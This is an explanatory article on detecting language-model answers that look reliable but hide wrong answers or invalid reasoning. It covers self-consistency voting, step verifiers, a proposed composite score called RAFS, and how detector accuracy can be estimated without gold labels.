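# Detecting silent failures in chain-of-thought answers without gold labels

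## Judging a model's answer when no answer key exists

Silent-failure detection is the task of finding language model outputs that look reliable but contain a wrong answer or faulty reasoning. A gold label, meaning a trusted reference answer, makes it possible to check the answer but not the reasoning. Mathematics and science benchmarks come with gold labels, but most questions people ask in practice do not, since someone who already had the answer would have little reason to ask. Without a gold label, the only evidence is the output itself, further outputs from the same model, and a second program's analysis of them. One proposal combines two signals: how much repeated answers agree, and how well the written reasoning holds up when checked.

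### Traces, samples and votes

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a procedure called decoding uses these probabilities to choose one. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so in principle the same question yields the same output on every run. Sampling draws the token at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. If $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ at temperature 1, sampling at temperature $T$ uses probabilities proportional to $p_i^{1/T}$. Two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1 have about 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding and repeated outputs stop differing.

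Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. The text of those steps is the trace. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed sampling many traces for the same question, at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7, and returning the commonest final answer. With $m$ samples whose answers are $a_1, \ldots, a_m$, the method returns

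$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a),$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if sample $i$ gave the answer $a$ and 0 otherwise. The traces drop out of the formula: only the answers count.

*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) gives an example of majority voting. A model is asked how many clips Natalia sold altogether if she sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May. Its five sampled answers are 72, 72, 62, 72 and 72, so the vote returns 72, which is correct. Consensus can be measured by the share of samples that agree with the vote, here four fifths, or by entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread.

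Wang and colleagues expected voting to help because correct traces tend to reach the same answer even when their steps differ, while faulty ones tend to reach different answers. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the right answer can still win the vote when a model reaches it only 30% of the time, provided the wrong answers are diverse. But if one wrong answer turns up 40% of the time, more samples make that answer more likely to win. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) documents this effect on hard science problems.

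In 2022, Wang and colleagues raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4% by taking the most common answer among 40 samples. Stronger models have less to gain. In a small study, Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 from 98% to 99.6% with 15 samples, using a second model rather than a vote count to pick the most consistent answer. A failure detector needs agreement among samples to be evidence of correctness, even if voting doesn't raise accuracy. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, finds that this evidence is weaker in models that reason at length, because their wrong answers coincide more often.

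### Reading the answer and checking the steps

Before anyone can count answers, a parser or a model has to read them out of the generated text, a step called answer extraction. Mehta tries four patterns in order: a LaTeX box around the result, the phrase "the answer is", an equals sign with a number at the end of a line, and, if all these fail, the last number in the response. The last pattern is error-prone, since it would read 2 as the answer from a response that ends with "72 clips over 2 months". Extraction errors like this can look like disagreement among answers. On a benchmark with four options per question, one of the models that Althoubi tested appeared to give 20 distinct answers, but only four remained once he excluded responses that the grader could not match to an option.

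A verifier judges the steps of the trace. It may be a program that recomputes the arithmetic, a second language model instructed to look for errors, or a scorer trained on marked solutions. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (Shukla, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that reads the problem and the trace up to a given step, then returns the probability that this step follows from what came before. Such scores measure step validity. A separate score, answer support, measures how strongly the trace entails the answer and how much the answer changes when someone changes a key step.

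The probabilities that a model assigns to its own solutions are a poor substitute for a verifier. Wang and colleagues weighted each vote by the model's length-adjusted probability for that output and got 74.1% on GSM8K, against 74.4% for an unweighted vote, because the model rated its right and wrong solutions as about equally likely. Verifiers also make mistakes, and a right answer can mislead them. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) examined models grading solutions that had a right answer but invalid reasoning. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, had learned to tell valid from invalid reasoning on solutions that the model graded correctly. The probe's accuracy fell below 50% on invalid solutions that the model had graded as valid.

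### Four true outcomes

Accuracy measures the share of answers that match the gold labels, not whether the reasoning is valid. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) separated the two as final-answer error and trace error. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a trace valid when its steps are correct under the rules of the domain and consistent with one another and with the final conclusion. Under that definition, a trace with a correct calculation is invalid if the model miscopies the result at the end. Shukla and colleagues judge the derivation separately from the final answer, so they count a miscopied result as a wrong answer after valid reasoning. Their approach gives four possible outcomes, each shown here with a trace on the clips problem.

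| True outcome | Trace | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and right | Half of 48 is 24. 48 + 24 = 72. | 72 |
| Invalid and right | Half of 48 is 22. 48 + 22 = 72. | 72 |
| Valid and wrong | Half of 48 is 24. 48 + 24 = 72. | 27 |
| Invalid and wrong | Half of 48 is 24. 48 + 24 = 62. | 62 |

In the invalid trace that ends in 72, the model makes two errors that cancel. It takes half of 48 to be 22 instead of 24, then adds 48 and 22 to get 72 instead of 70. In the trace that ends in 27, the calculation is sound, but the model swaps the digits when it states the result. Accuracy counts both outputs with the answer 72 as correct and the other two as wrong.

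The two outputs need different handling. Errors that cancel on one problem may not cancel on a slightly different one, so the output that reached 72 by luck is weak evidence that the model can do such sums. Shukla and colleagues give a cruder example, in which a trace computes the profit on an item bought for \$40 and sold for \$55 as \$10, then adds an unexplained "\$5 adjustment" to reach the correct \$15. To repair the output that ends in 27, someone only has to read the result off the trace again, and solving the problem afresh would risk losing a sound derivation.

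Outside constructed examples, models do reach right answers through flawed reasoning and wrong answers after correct reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts right answers with flawed reasoning into six types, including the "miracle step", where the model arrives at a crucial result by a route that annotators could not follow. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (2025) describes the "unfaithful conclusion", as when a model derives x = 5 and then concludes that x = 7. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026) also reports wrong answers after correct reasoning, on logic problems that use unfamiliar operators.

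*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) uses a similar grid of right and wrong chains against right and wrong answers, but it counts a chain as right if it reaches the correct answer. The trace with "48 + 22 = 72" therefore counts as right, despite the arithmetic error.

Validity also differs from faithfulness, which is whether the trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. Mehta measures faithfulness by asking the model for the answer alone and checking whether it differs from the answer given after reasoning. Mehta notes that a trace can pass this test and still contain logical errors. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) finds that misleading traces do occur on ordinary prompts, though rarely, and concludes that traces are better for flagging unreliable outputs than for certifying good ones.

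### Two meanings of "silent failure"

Shukla and colleagues use "silent reasoning failure" to mean a correct answer with invalid reasoning. Oladri, Priya and Wu (2026) use the term similarly in *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning*, but their category of "hollow convergence" is somewhat wider. It covers correct answers whose traces skip essential steps, state conclusions without deriving them, or merely restate the question, so a trace can qualify without containing a false step. These failures don't harm a user who cares only about the answer, though similar reasoning could produce a wrong answer another time.

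In older work on classifiers, "silent failure" means nearly the opposite. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) applies the term to a wrong prediction with a high confidence score. There is no written reasoning to inspect, and the failure is silent because the score gives no sign of the error. Such failures occur even when a classifier is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches its actual rate of success. Of 1,000 predictions that a perfectly calibrated classifier makes at 95% confidence, about 50 are wrong.

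Language model researchers have also adopted this usage. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) audited Apple's on-device model for errors that it stated with a confidence of at least 80 out of 100. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) examined coding agents that produce almost the same wrong fix on every run.

From here on, "silent failure" means any output that looks reliable although its answer or its reasoning is wrong. An unsupported right answer is a correct answer whose trace is invalid or does not lead to it. A self-consistent error is a wrong answer that the model repeats across samples. A model can state high confidence in a wrong answer without repeating it. The model that Pandey and colleagues audited gave its factual answers an average confidence of 98.8 out of 100, yet comparing five samples exposed many of its errors because the answers differed.

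### True outcomes and observed signals

Sorting outputs into the four true outcomes requires a gold answer and an expert judgement of the trace. The expert judgement is more subjective. Two annotators working with Oladri and colleagues agreed on 279 of 300 outputs, and all 21 disagreements were about whether a correct answer had sufficient reasoning.

When a model is in use, neither label is available, but an observer can compute consensus and the verifier's scores. Applying a threshold to each also produces four combinations, and Shukla and colleagues propose warnings for two of them. High consensus with weak reasoning gets a silent-failure flag, while low consensus with sound reasoning that entails its answer gets an extraction flag. This grid differs from the first because consensus measures whether a set of samples agree with one another, not whether any one output is correct.

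The clips problem shows how much the grids can differ. Suppose that all five samples contain the faulty sum 48 + 24 = 62 and that the verifier catches it. Consensus is high, step validity is low, and the silent-failure flag marks a wrong answer. Five samples that all contain "48 + 22 = 72" produce the same signals, but their answer is right. Five sound traces also produce these signals if the verifier wrongly rejects one of their steps. If the verifier misses the faulty sum in the first case, the repeated answer of 62 is not flagged.

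Low consensus is no easier to interpret. In another of Mehta's examples, a babysitter earns \$12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. A single trace uses valid reasoning to reach the correct answer, \$10, while five samples give 10, 12, 12, 12 and 10. The disagreement comes from mistakes in other samples, and re-extracting the answer would not fix them.

### Measuring a detector

Researchers therefore test detectors on labeled questions and hide the labels from the detector until scoring. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are failures, a detector might flag 80 of the failures and 90 of the 900 sound outputs. Sensitivity is the share of failures it flags, here 80%. Specificity is the share of sound outputs it leaves unflagged, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are failures, here 80 of 170, or 47%. Bungert and colleagues would call the 20 unflagged failures silent.

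Precision depends heavily on how common failures are. If only 10 of the 1,000 outputs were failures, a detector with the same sensitivity and specificity would raise 8 correct flags and 99 false ones, and its precision would drop to about 7%.

These three figures require a threshold above which the detector raises a flag. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen sound output, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In the audit by Pandey and colleagues, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.47 on factual questions, and a classifier using 15 features visible to any user, such as length and hedging, scored 0.55 on the model's confident answers. Comparing five samples scored 0.75 on factual questions and 0.79 on arithmetic.

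An AUROC far below 0.5 usually means that the signal is informative but is being read in the wrong direction. Althoubi notes that this mistake turns an AUROC of 0.72 into 0.28. The correct direction can change even within one model. In his experiments, a high answer probability predicted a correct answer with the reasoning mode off and a wrong answer with it on. A signal that ranks answers well also may not improve decisions. Output length reached an AUROC of 0.965 on one of his benchmarks, but weighting votes by confidence signals never significantly beat a plain majority vote across 280 combinations of method, dataset and model.

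## The four-quadrant rule and the scores behind it

Both flags come from the Reasoning-Answer Faithfulness Score (RAFS), which Shukla and colleagues proposed in July 2026. RAFS rates a single output from 0 to 100 by combining four components: step validity, answer support, consensus, and the stability of the reasoning among samples that share an answer. It covers only mathematical problems. The July 2026 version of the paper reports no experimental results, so the scores in the worked examples are illustrative.

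RAFS can score a question without its gold label, but it depends on labels for other questions. Shukla and colleagues fit the weights and thresholds on a development set in which experts have sorted outputs into the four true outcomes. They also calibrate the verifier's probabilities on labeled steps.

To score an output, the model writes a primary trace and answer by greedy decoding, then generates 16 more samples at a temperature above zero. Step validity and answer support describe the primary trace, while consensus and stability describe the 16 samples. None of the formulas compares the primary answer with the most common sampled answer. If the primary trace for the clips problem contains the faulty sum 48 + 24 = 62 and all 16 samples give 72, consensus is perfect and step validity is low. The output is then flagged as a silent failure, even though its answer differs from every sample.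 A system using RAFS would have to check separately that the primary answer matches the most common sampled one.

### Step validity

RAFS first splits the trace into $T$ steps, each ideally containing one claim. If $q_t$ is the verifier's score for step $t$, the step validity of the whole trace is

$$P_R = \rho\,G + (1-\rho)\min(q_1,\ldots,q_T), \qquad G = \bigl[(q_1+\epsilon)\cdots(q_T+\epsilon)\bigr]^{1/T},$$

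where $\rho$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that keeps $G$ above zero when a step scores zero.

$G$ is the geometric mean of the step scores. Multiplying the scores together would penalize long traces for their length alone. Twenty steps that each score 0.95 have a product of 0.36 but a geometric mean of 0.95. But a long trace dilutes a bad step. If one step scores 0.10 and the rest score 0.95, the geometric mean is 0.61 for a trace of five steps and 0.85 for a trace of twenty, even though one false step can ruin a derivation of any length. The minimum step score is 0.10 in both cases. With $\rho = 0.5$, the combined scores are 0.35 and 0.47, so including the minimum reduces the dilution but doesn't remove it.

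Taking the minimum also makes the score more vulnerable to verifier mistakes. If a verifier rejects 2% of sound steps, and these mistakes are independent, it rejects at least one step in about 10% of sound five-step traces and 33% of sound twenty-step traces.

Where a program can run a calculation, its result overrides a language model's judgement. RAFS also reports the earliest step that scores below a set threshold, so a reviewer knows where to look. However, arithmetic checks miss some failures, because a model can set up the wrong equation and then solve it correctly. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) found no false equation in two thirds of the failures of the model it examined.

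Shukla and colleagues require the verifier to come from a different model family than the model that wrote the trace, because related models may share misconceptions. DeepSeek might judge Llama's traces, for example, but a larger Llama model could not. Some evidence suggests that a verifier from the same family can still be useful. In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), one model defended its answers to graduate-level science questions while another challenged them. The most precise pairing was GPT-5.4 with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. Answers that the smaller model accepted without revision were right 97.6% of the time but covered only 43% of the questions. The experiment did not score individual steps, so it does not show how often related models miss the same faulty step.

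### Answer support

Every step in a trace can be sound and the trace can still fail to establish the submitted answer. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026) found this in 94 of 2,598 responses to 866 questions that required models to combine several pieces of evidence. The reasoning was incomplete in 25 of the 94 responses and disconnected from the answer in the other 69.

RAFS measures this link partly through entailment. The verifier estimates $e$, the probability that the complete trace entails the final answer. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* used a similar measure, in which a trained entailment model takes the trace as its premise and a sentence stating the answer as its hypothesis. The paper cautions that this score may also reflect how well the response fits the question.

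A model could settle on an answer and then write a trace that appears to justify it, and that trace would score well on entailment. RAFS therefore adds counterfactual sensitivity, which measures whether changing a step changes the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning* illustrates the idea with a trace that calculates 5! as 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 120. Changing the product to 100 makes the model answer 100, while replacing only the multiplication signs with the word "times" leaves its answer at 120.

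RAFS applies this test to pivotal steps, which it can find by leaving out one step at a time and measuring the effect. A model writes an altered version $R^{(j)}$ of the trace in which step $j$ reaches a different conclusion, and the system records which way the answer should move. A separate model, the answer head, then reads the altered trace and gives an answer. The quantity $\Delta_j$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures whether the answer moved as predicted. If $n$ steps have admissible edits, with results $\Delta_1, \ldots, \Delta_n$, then

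$$I_{RA} = \frac{\Delta_1+\cdots+\Delta_n}{n}, \qquad S_{RA} = (1-\lambda)I_{RA} + \lambda e.$$

Here $I_{RA}$ is counterfactual sensitivity, $S_{RA}$ is answer support, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on entailment. If $e$ is 0.9 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, answer support is 0.7 when one of two edits moves the answer as predicted and 0.45 when neither does.

An edit is admissible only if it meets five conditions:

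- It changes one claim in one step and leaves the problem and all other steps alone.
- It is small. The number of inserted, deleted or replaced tokens, divided by the length of the longer version of the step, is at most 0.20 by default. The edit adds no new premise or justification.
- It keeps the same entities, units, variables and type of claim, and it creates no contradiction beyond the direct implications of the change.
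- The edited step is grammatical and does not reveal the answer that should follow from it.
- A program approves the edit if it can execute the claim. Otherwise, two validators that did not write the edit must both accept it.

RAFS applies these rules before it reads the new answer, so it cannot keep an edit just because the edit had the desired effect. By default, it abstains if fewer than two edits are admissible, because a lack of admissible edits is not evidence that the trace is unfaithful.

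The size limit excludes many short steps. If each word, number or symbol counts as one token, changing 24 to 26 in "Half of 48 is 24" replaces one token in five, which is exactly 0.20. Changing the number in "x = 5" replaces one token in three, so the edit is too large.

The rules also conflict. If the trace for the clips problem is edited to say that half of 48 is 26, the next step still reads "48 + 24 = 72". An answer head could reasonably return 72, which would give a sound trace a sensitivity of zero. Changing the last step to give 74 would probably move the answer, but it would also reveal the expected answer, which the rules forbid. In the 5! illustration, the line that states the final answer changes along with the mistake. RAFS could likewise let a model rewrite everything after the edited step, but then the new answer might reflect fresh reasoning as well as the edit.

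### Consensus

The system next groups equivalent answers, such as 0.5 and 1/2, into classes. If $p(a)$ is the share of the samples that give answer $a$, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of answer classes, consensus is

$$C_A = 1-\frac{H(p)}{\log(\max(2,|\mathcal{A}|))}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}}p(a)\log p(a).$$

The entropy $H(p)$ is zero when all samples agree and largest when they split evenly. Dividing by the logarithm of the number of classes keeps the result between 0 and 1. The formula uses a minimum of 2 classes to avoid dividing by the logarithm of 1, which is zero.

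Shukla and colleagues do not specify whether $\mathcal{A}$ contains only the answers that appear in the samples or every possible answer. The choice matters a lot, as these splits of 16 samples show.

| Split of 16 samples | Share of commonest answer | Consensus, counting observed answers | Consensus, counting four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 15–1 | 94% | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| 14–2 | 88% | 0.46 | 0.73 |
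| 12–4 | 75% | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| 8–4–4 | 50% | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 8–8 | 50% | 0 | 0.50 |

Counting only observed answers can raise consensus when the answers become more scattered. An 8–8 split scores 0, but dividing one group of 8 into 4 and 4 raises the score to about 0.05, because the third answer increases the divisor from $\log 2$ to $\log 3$. With a fixed set of four options, the same change lowers consensus from 0.50 to 0.25. Open-ended problems have no fixed set of options, but dividing by the logarithm of the number of samples would also give the 8–8 split the higher score.

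Consensus based on observed answers also falls much faster than the majority share. One dissenting sample in 16 lowers the score by a third. When 12 of 16 samples agree, the majority share is 0.75 but consensus is only 0.19, which is low enough to help trigger an extraction flag under many thresholds.

### Stability among traces with the same answer

Samples can reach the same answer through reasoning that conflicts. RAFS therefore compares the traces that end in the commonest answer. It reduces each trace to an ordered list of claims, with numbers, units and variable names in a standard form. A language model trained to judge entailment then compares pairs of claims, and the distance between claims $c$ and $c'$ is

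$$d_c(c,c') = 1-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[p(c\Rightarrow c')+p(c'\Rightarrow c)\right].$$

Two paraphrases entail each other, so their distance is close to 0. Two contradictory claims have a distance close to 1. To compare whole traces, RAFS matches their claims in order at the lowest total distance, adding 1 for each claim without a match, and divides the total by the number of claims in the longer trace. Stability is one minus the average distance between pairs of traces. If $k$ samples give the commonest answer, they form $k(k-1)/2$ pairs. With $d_{ij}$ as the distance between traces $i$ and $j$, stability is

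$$D_R = 1-\frac{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}}{k(k-1)/2}.$$

Three traces with pairwise distances of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 have a stability of 0.8. Fifteen traces require 105 pairwise comparisons. If fewer than two traces support the most common answer, RAFS sets stability to zero and abstains.

High stability does not guarantee correct reasoning. Fifteen traces that all contain the incorrect sum 48 + 24 = 62 would be almost perfectly stable. Valid traces can also have low stability if they use different methods. For the clips problem, one trace might halve 48 and add the result to 48, while another multiplies 48 by 1.5, so the two would share few claims. Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that different proofs can support the same answer and recommend comparing claims instead of wording. That helps with paraphrases but not with proofs that make different claims.

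*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) uses a simpler stability measure for medical questions. It runs each question ten times and averages the embedding similarity of the 45 pairs of explanations. An embedding represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. This takes less compute than checking entailment, but contradictory claims can have similar embeddings. The paper separately tests whether the explanation matters to the answer. It takes five concepts that the model cited, removes each one from the question, and counts how many removals change the answer. Keeping the two scores separate lets readers check whether stable explanations are also the ones that affect answers. RAFS also reports its components separately, but it combines them into one number as well.

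### One number from four components

The composite score is a weighted geometric mean of the components:

$$\text{RAFS} = 100\exp\left(\sum_{m}w_m\log(s_m+\epsilon)\right),$$

where the scores $s_m$ are $P_R$, $S_{RA}$, $C_A$ and $D_R$, and the weights $w_m$ add up to 1.

Shukla and colleagues have not calibrated the weights, so they assign no overall score to the profit example, in which an item bought for \$40 sells for \$55. Suppose that the verifier scores the wrong subtraction (55 − 40 = 10) at 0.1, the unexplained \$5 adjustment at 0.3 and the final sum of \$15 at 0.9. The geometric mean of these scores is 0.3 and their minimum is 0.1, so with $\rho = 0.5$ step validity is 0.2. If the verifier also scores entailment at 0.5 and one of two edits changes the answer, answer support is 0.5. If all 16 samples answer \$15 by similar routes, consensus is 1 and stability might be 0.9. With equal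 weights, RAFS is 100 times the fourth root of 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.9, or about 55.

Another output might score 0.9 on step validity, answer support and stability, but have samples that split 8–4–4. Its consensus would then be 0.05 and its RAFS about 44, which is lower than the first output's 55 even though its derivation is sound. The four components show which output has faulty reasoning and which may have an extraction problem, but the RAFS values alone do not.

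Shukla and colleagues chose the geometric mean so that strong components could not hide a failed one. If three components are 0.9 and the fourth is zero, the arithmetic mean is still about 0.68, while the geometric mean is close to zero. Taking the minimum would also give zero, but then one badly calibrated component could determine the result in every case.

They also derive the formula from a set of conditions. The most important is that a 1% change in component $m$ must always change the composite $f$ by about $w_m$ percent, or

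$$\frac{\partial\log f}{\partial\log s_m} = w_m.$$

Integrating gives $\log f = \sum_m w_m\log s_m + c$, and requiring $f = 1$ when every component is 1 makes $c$ zero. But these conditions already describe a weighted geometric mean, so the derivation gives little independent reason to choose one.

The composite also treats every component as necessary evidence, which is hard to defend for consensus. An 8–8 split brings the composite close to zero, however good the primary derivation is. Yet the extraction flag rests on the assumption that a derivation can be sound even when the sampled answers differ. RAFS therefore gives its lowest scores to some of the outputs whose reasoning its own repair procedure would preserve.

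### Four signal cells and their actions

RAFS accepts an output if its composite score is above an upper threshold and uncertainty is low, sends it for review or regeneration if the score is below a lower threshold, and abstains if the score is in between. It chooses a repair from the component scores, using consensus and reasoning quality to sort outputs into four cells. Whether these cells identify the true cause of a problem is a separate question.

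| Consensus | Reasoning | Warning | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Strong | None | Accept the answer |
| High | Weak | Silent-failure flag | Solve the problem again independently |
| Low | Strong | Extraction flag | Keep the trace and extract the answer again |
| Low | Weak | General uncertainty | Regenerate or abstain |

The two flags are based on slightly different measures of reasoning quality, and neither depends on stability. Low step validity or low answer support is enough to trigger a silent-failure flag. An extraction flag requires high step validity and high entailment but does not depend on counterfactual sensitivity.

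After a silent-failure flag, another solver works on the problem without seeing the original trace or answer. It may use a different prompt, a different model or a symbolic method. Editing the original trace would be riskier, because the repeated answer could bias every repair toward the same result. The system compares intermediate claims first, then final answers. If the new solution confirms the answer by a validated route, it replaces the original explanation. If it reaches a different answer by a different valid route, the case goes to a more capable system or a person. The instructions are unclear about a solver that reaches the same answer by a different route. This is likely in the profit example, where an independent solver would subtract 40 from 55 and get 15.

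After an extraction flag, the system leaves the trace unchanged, because regenerating it could replace a valid derivation with a worse one. It reads the answer from the trace's final supported claim and checks signs, units, rounding and, on multiple-choice questions, whether the value matches the selected option. Shukla and colleagues count the repair as a success if the trace entails the new answer and consensus increases. But consensus depends only on the 16 samples, so correcting the primary answer cannot change it. For consensus to increase, the system would also have to re-extract the answers from the samples.

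When reasoning is weak and consensus is low, the system should try again or give no answer. If the verifier can locate the first suspect step, the system can keep the steps before it and generate several replacements for the rest. It chooses the replacement with the highest RAFS if that score improves by a set margin and reaches the acceptance threshold. The system can use the same procedure whenever step validity is low, so the procedure overlaps with the silent-failure flag, and the paper does not clearly state which has priority. Choosing the highest of several imperfect scores also tends to favor candidates that the verifier has overrated. Shukla and colleagues plan to measure how often a repair raises RAFS without improving the reasoning, as judged by an expert.

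Sedoc and colleagues provide some evidence on the two high-consensus cells, using their own verifier instead of RAFS. When all samples agreed, 96.3% of the answers the verifier accepted were right, compared with 77.1% of the 35 it rejected. The verifier caught 8 of the 12 wrong answers on which all samples agreed, but it also rejected 27 right ones. Some of those 27 may have had faulty reasoning, which accuracy does not measure.

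According to *Detection Is Not Enough*, acting on a detector's flags improves accuracy only if the detector's precision exceeds a threshold that depends on the action. If the action repairs a fraction $r$ of wrong answers and spoils a fraction $d$ of right ones, precision must exceed $d/(r+d)$. Of the 35 rejected answers, 8 were wrong, so the precision was 23%. An action that repaired 30% of wrong answers and spoiled 5% of right ones would need a precision above 14%, so it would help on average. If it repaired only 10%, it would need a precision above 33% and would do more harm than good. The model in the paper rarely repaired a wrong answer when it tried again, so better detection did not raise its accuracy.

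### Cost and abstention

Shukla and colleagues estimate that a full RAFS calculation uses 12 to 25 times as many tokens as answering the question once. Their example takes 31 model calls:

- one call for the primary solution and 16 for the samples
- one call to verify all the steps together
- two calls to analyze support and find pivotal steps
- three calls to write edits and six to validate them
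- two calls to answer from the admitted edits

Many of these calls can run in parallel, so the user would wait for four to seven rounds. The lower estimate of 12 looks optimistic because sixteen samples as long as the primary trace already use 16 times its output tokens. The total could be 12 only if the samples were shorter or the calculation counted a long shared prompt once.

RAFS-lite uses four samples and skips the counterfactual edits, which reduces the minimum to seven calls. With four samples, however, a single dissenting answer lowers consensus from 1 to 0.19 if the formula counts only observed answers. Without the edits, RAFS-lite also cannot show whether the answer depends on the trace. Shukla and colleagues would reserve the full version for expert review, dataset audits and difficult or important cases.

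The rules for edits create a second cost, because RAFS abstains when fewer than two edits are admissible. As a planning assumption, Shukla and colleagues give each edit a 55% chance of passing. If the chances are independent, the probability that fewer than two of three edits pass is

$$0.45^3 + 3(0.55)(0.45)^2 \approx 42.5\%.$$

With five edits, it falls to 13.1%. The paper describes the 42.5% as the probability of "two or fewer" admissions, but that probability would be 83.4%. This wording doesn't match the abstention rule, although the paper's figures do.

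Real abstention rates could be much higher, because some traces are harder to edit than others. Suppose edits pass 90% of the time on half the traces and 20% of the time on the other half. The average is still 55%, but RAFS would abstain on 37% of traces after five attempts, almost three times the planned rate. Shukla and colleagues consider an abstention rate of about 40% tolerable for auditing a few important solutions, but not for scoring a whole benchmark.

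Abstention loses more information than necessary because of the order of the calculation. The algorithm checks the number of admissible edits after calculating step validity but before sampling any answers. If it finds too few edits, it abstains and never calculates consensus. A trace with an obvious false step can therefore go unflagged as a silent failure because its steps were too short to edit. Reporting the available components would avoid this, since low step validity and high consensus are enough to raise the flag without any edits.

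### The planned study

Shukla and colleagues describe a pilot and a larger preregistered study, for which they fix the hypotheses and analysis before seeing the results. The pilot would use 100 problems, half from GSM8K and half from the competition benchmark MATH, to measure cost and the share of edits that pass. The July 2026 version contains no pilot data, and they warn that its illustrative scores are not observations.

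The main study would test Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models, mostly with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on the same two benchmarks. Two annotators would judge 2,400 responses, and a third would settle disagreements. They would first read each trace with its answer hidden, so that a correct answer could not influence their view of the reasoning. The study has four hypotheses:

- Answer accuracy overestimates valid reasoning, because it counts right answers with invalid reasoning as successes.
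- RAFS identifies these cases better than answer consensus or the average step score.
- Counterfactual sensitivity contributes most when the answer is right but the reasoning is invalid.
- Stability detects cases in which samples share an answer but justify it differently, which answer entropy alone misses.

Accuracy exceeds the share of valid traces only if there are more right answers with invalid reasoning than wrong answers with valid reasoning.

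Shukla and colleagues would compare detectors by AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarizes precision across all levels of recall. A random score has an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of failures in the data. They assume that 10% of responses are right answers with invalid reasoning, which would give about 240 cases. They also assume that the best existing method reaches an AUPRC of 0.30. In simulations under these assumptions, the study had an 81% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.068. If such cases are rarer than assumed, annotators would look for more of them among right answers with low step scores, and the researchers would reweight the results to correct for the extra sampling.

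Because the study defines a silent failure as a right answer with invalid reasoning, a high suspicion score for a self-consistent error counts as a false alarm under this measure, even though the warning is useful. Recognizing an output as both invalid and wrong would, however, earn credit under the study's main measure, which scores how well RAFS sorts outputs into all four true outcomes. *When Shallow Wins* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues) instead defines a silent failure as a confident wrong answer, and finds that these make up 8.8% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's predictions.

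## What two imperfect signals can establish without labels

A system that follows the four-quadrant rule can count the outputs in each cell, but the counts don't show how many are wrong. Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare two tests for a disease without an error-free test, or gold standard, to check them against. Their methods apply here if we treat a wrong answer as the disease, and low consensus and rejection by the verifier as positive results on the two tests.

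### Three frequencies for five unknowns

Two tests that each give a positive or negative result sort outputs into four cells. The cells' shares add up to 1, so only three are free to vary. Walter and Irwig (1988) point out in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* that there are five unknowns: the share of cases with the disease, and the sensitivity and specificity of each test.

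Let $\theta$ be the share of answers that are wrong. Test $h$ has sensitivity $s_h$ and specificity $1-f_h$, so $f_h$ is the share of right answers that it flags. If the two tests err independently once the truth is fixed, the share of outputs that both tests flag is

$$\theta s_1 s_2 + (1-\theta) f_1 f_2,$$

and similar formulas give the other three cells. Very different values of the unknowns can produce the same four cells. Here are 1,000 outputs with two explanations that fit them equally well.

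| Consensus | Verifier | Outputs | Errors if 20% are wrong | Errors if 40% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Accepts | 672 | 24 | 108 |
| High | Rejects | 128 | 56 | 116 |
| Low | Accepts | 108 | 36 | 84 |
| Low | Rejects | 92 | 84 | 92 |

If 20% of the answers are wrong, the counts fit a consensus test that catches 60% of errors and a verifier that catches 70%, each with a specificity of 90%. If 40% are wrong, the same counts fit a consensus test that catches 44% of errors with a specificity of 96%, and a verifier that catches 52% with a specificity of 98%. The silent-failure flag, raised on the 128 outputs with high consensus and a rejected trace, has a precision of 44% in the first case and 91% in the second. The error rates among the 672 accepted outputs are 4% and 16%, respectively. Collecting more outputs wouldn't show which explanation is correct, because both predict the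 same frequencies.

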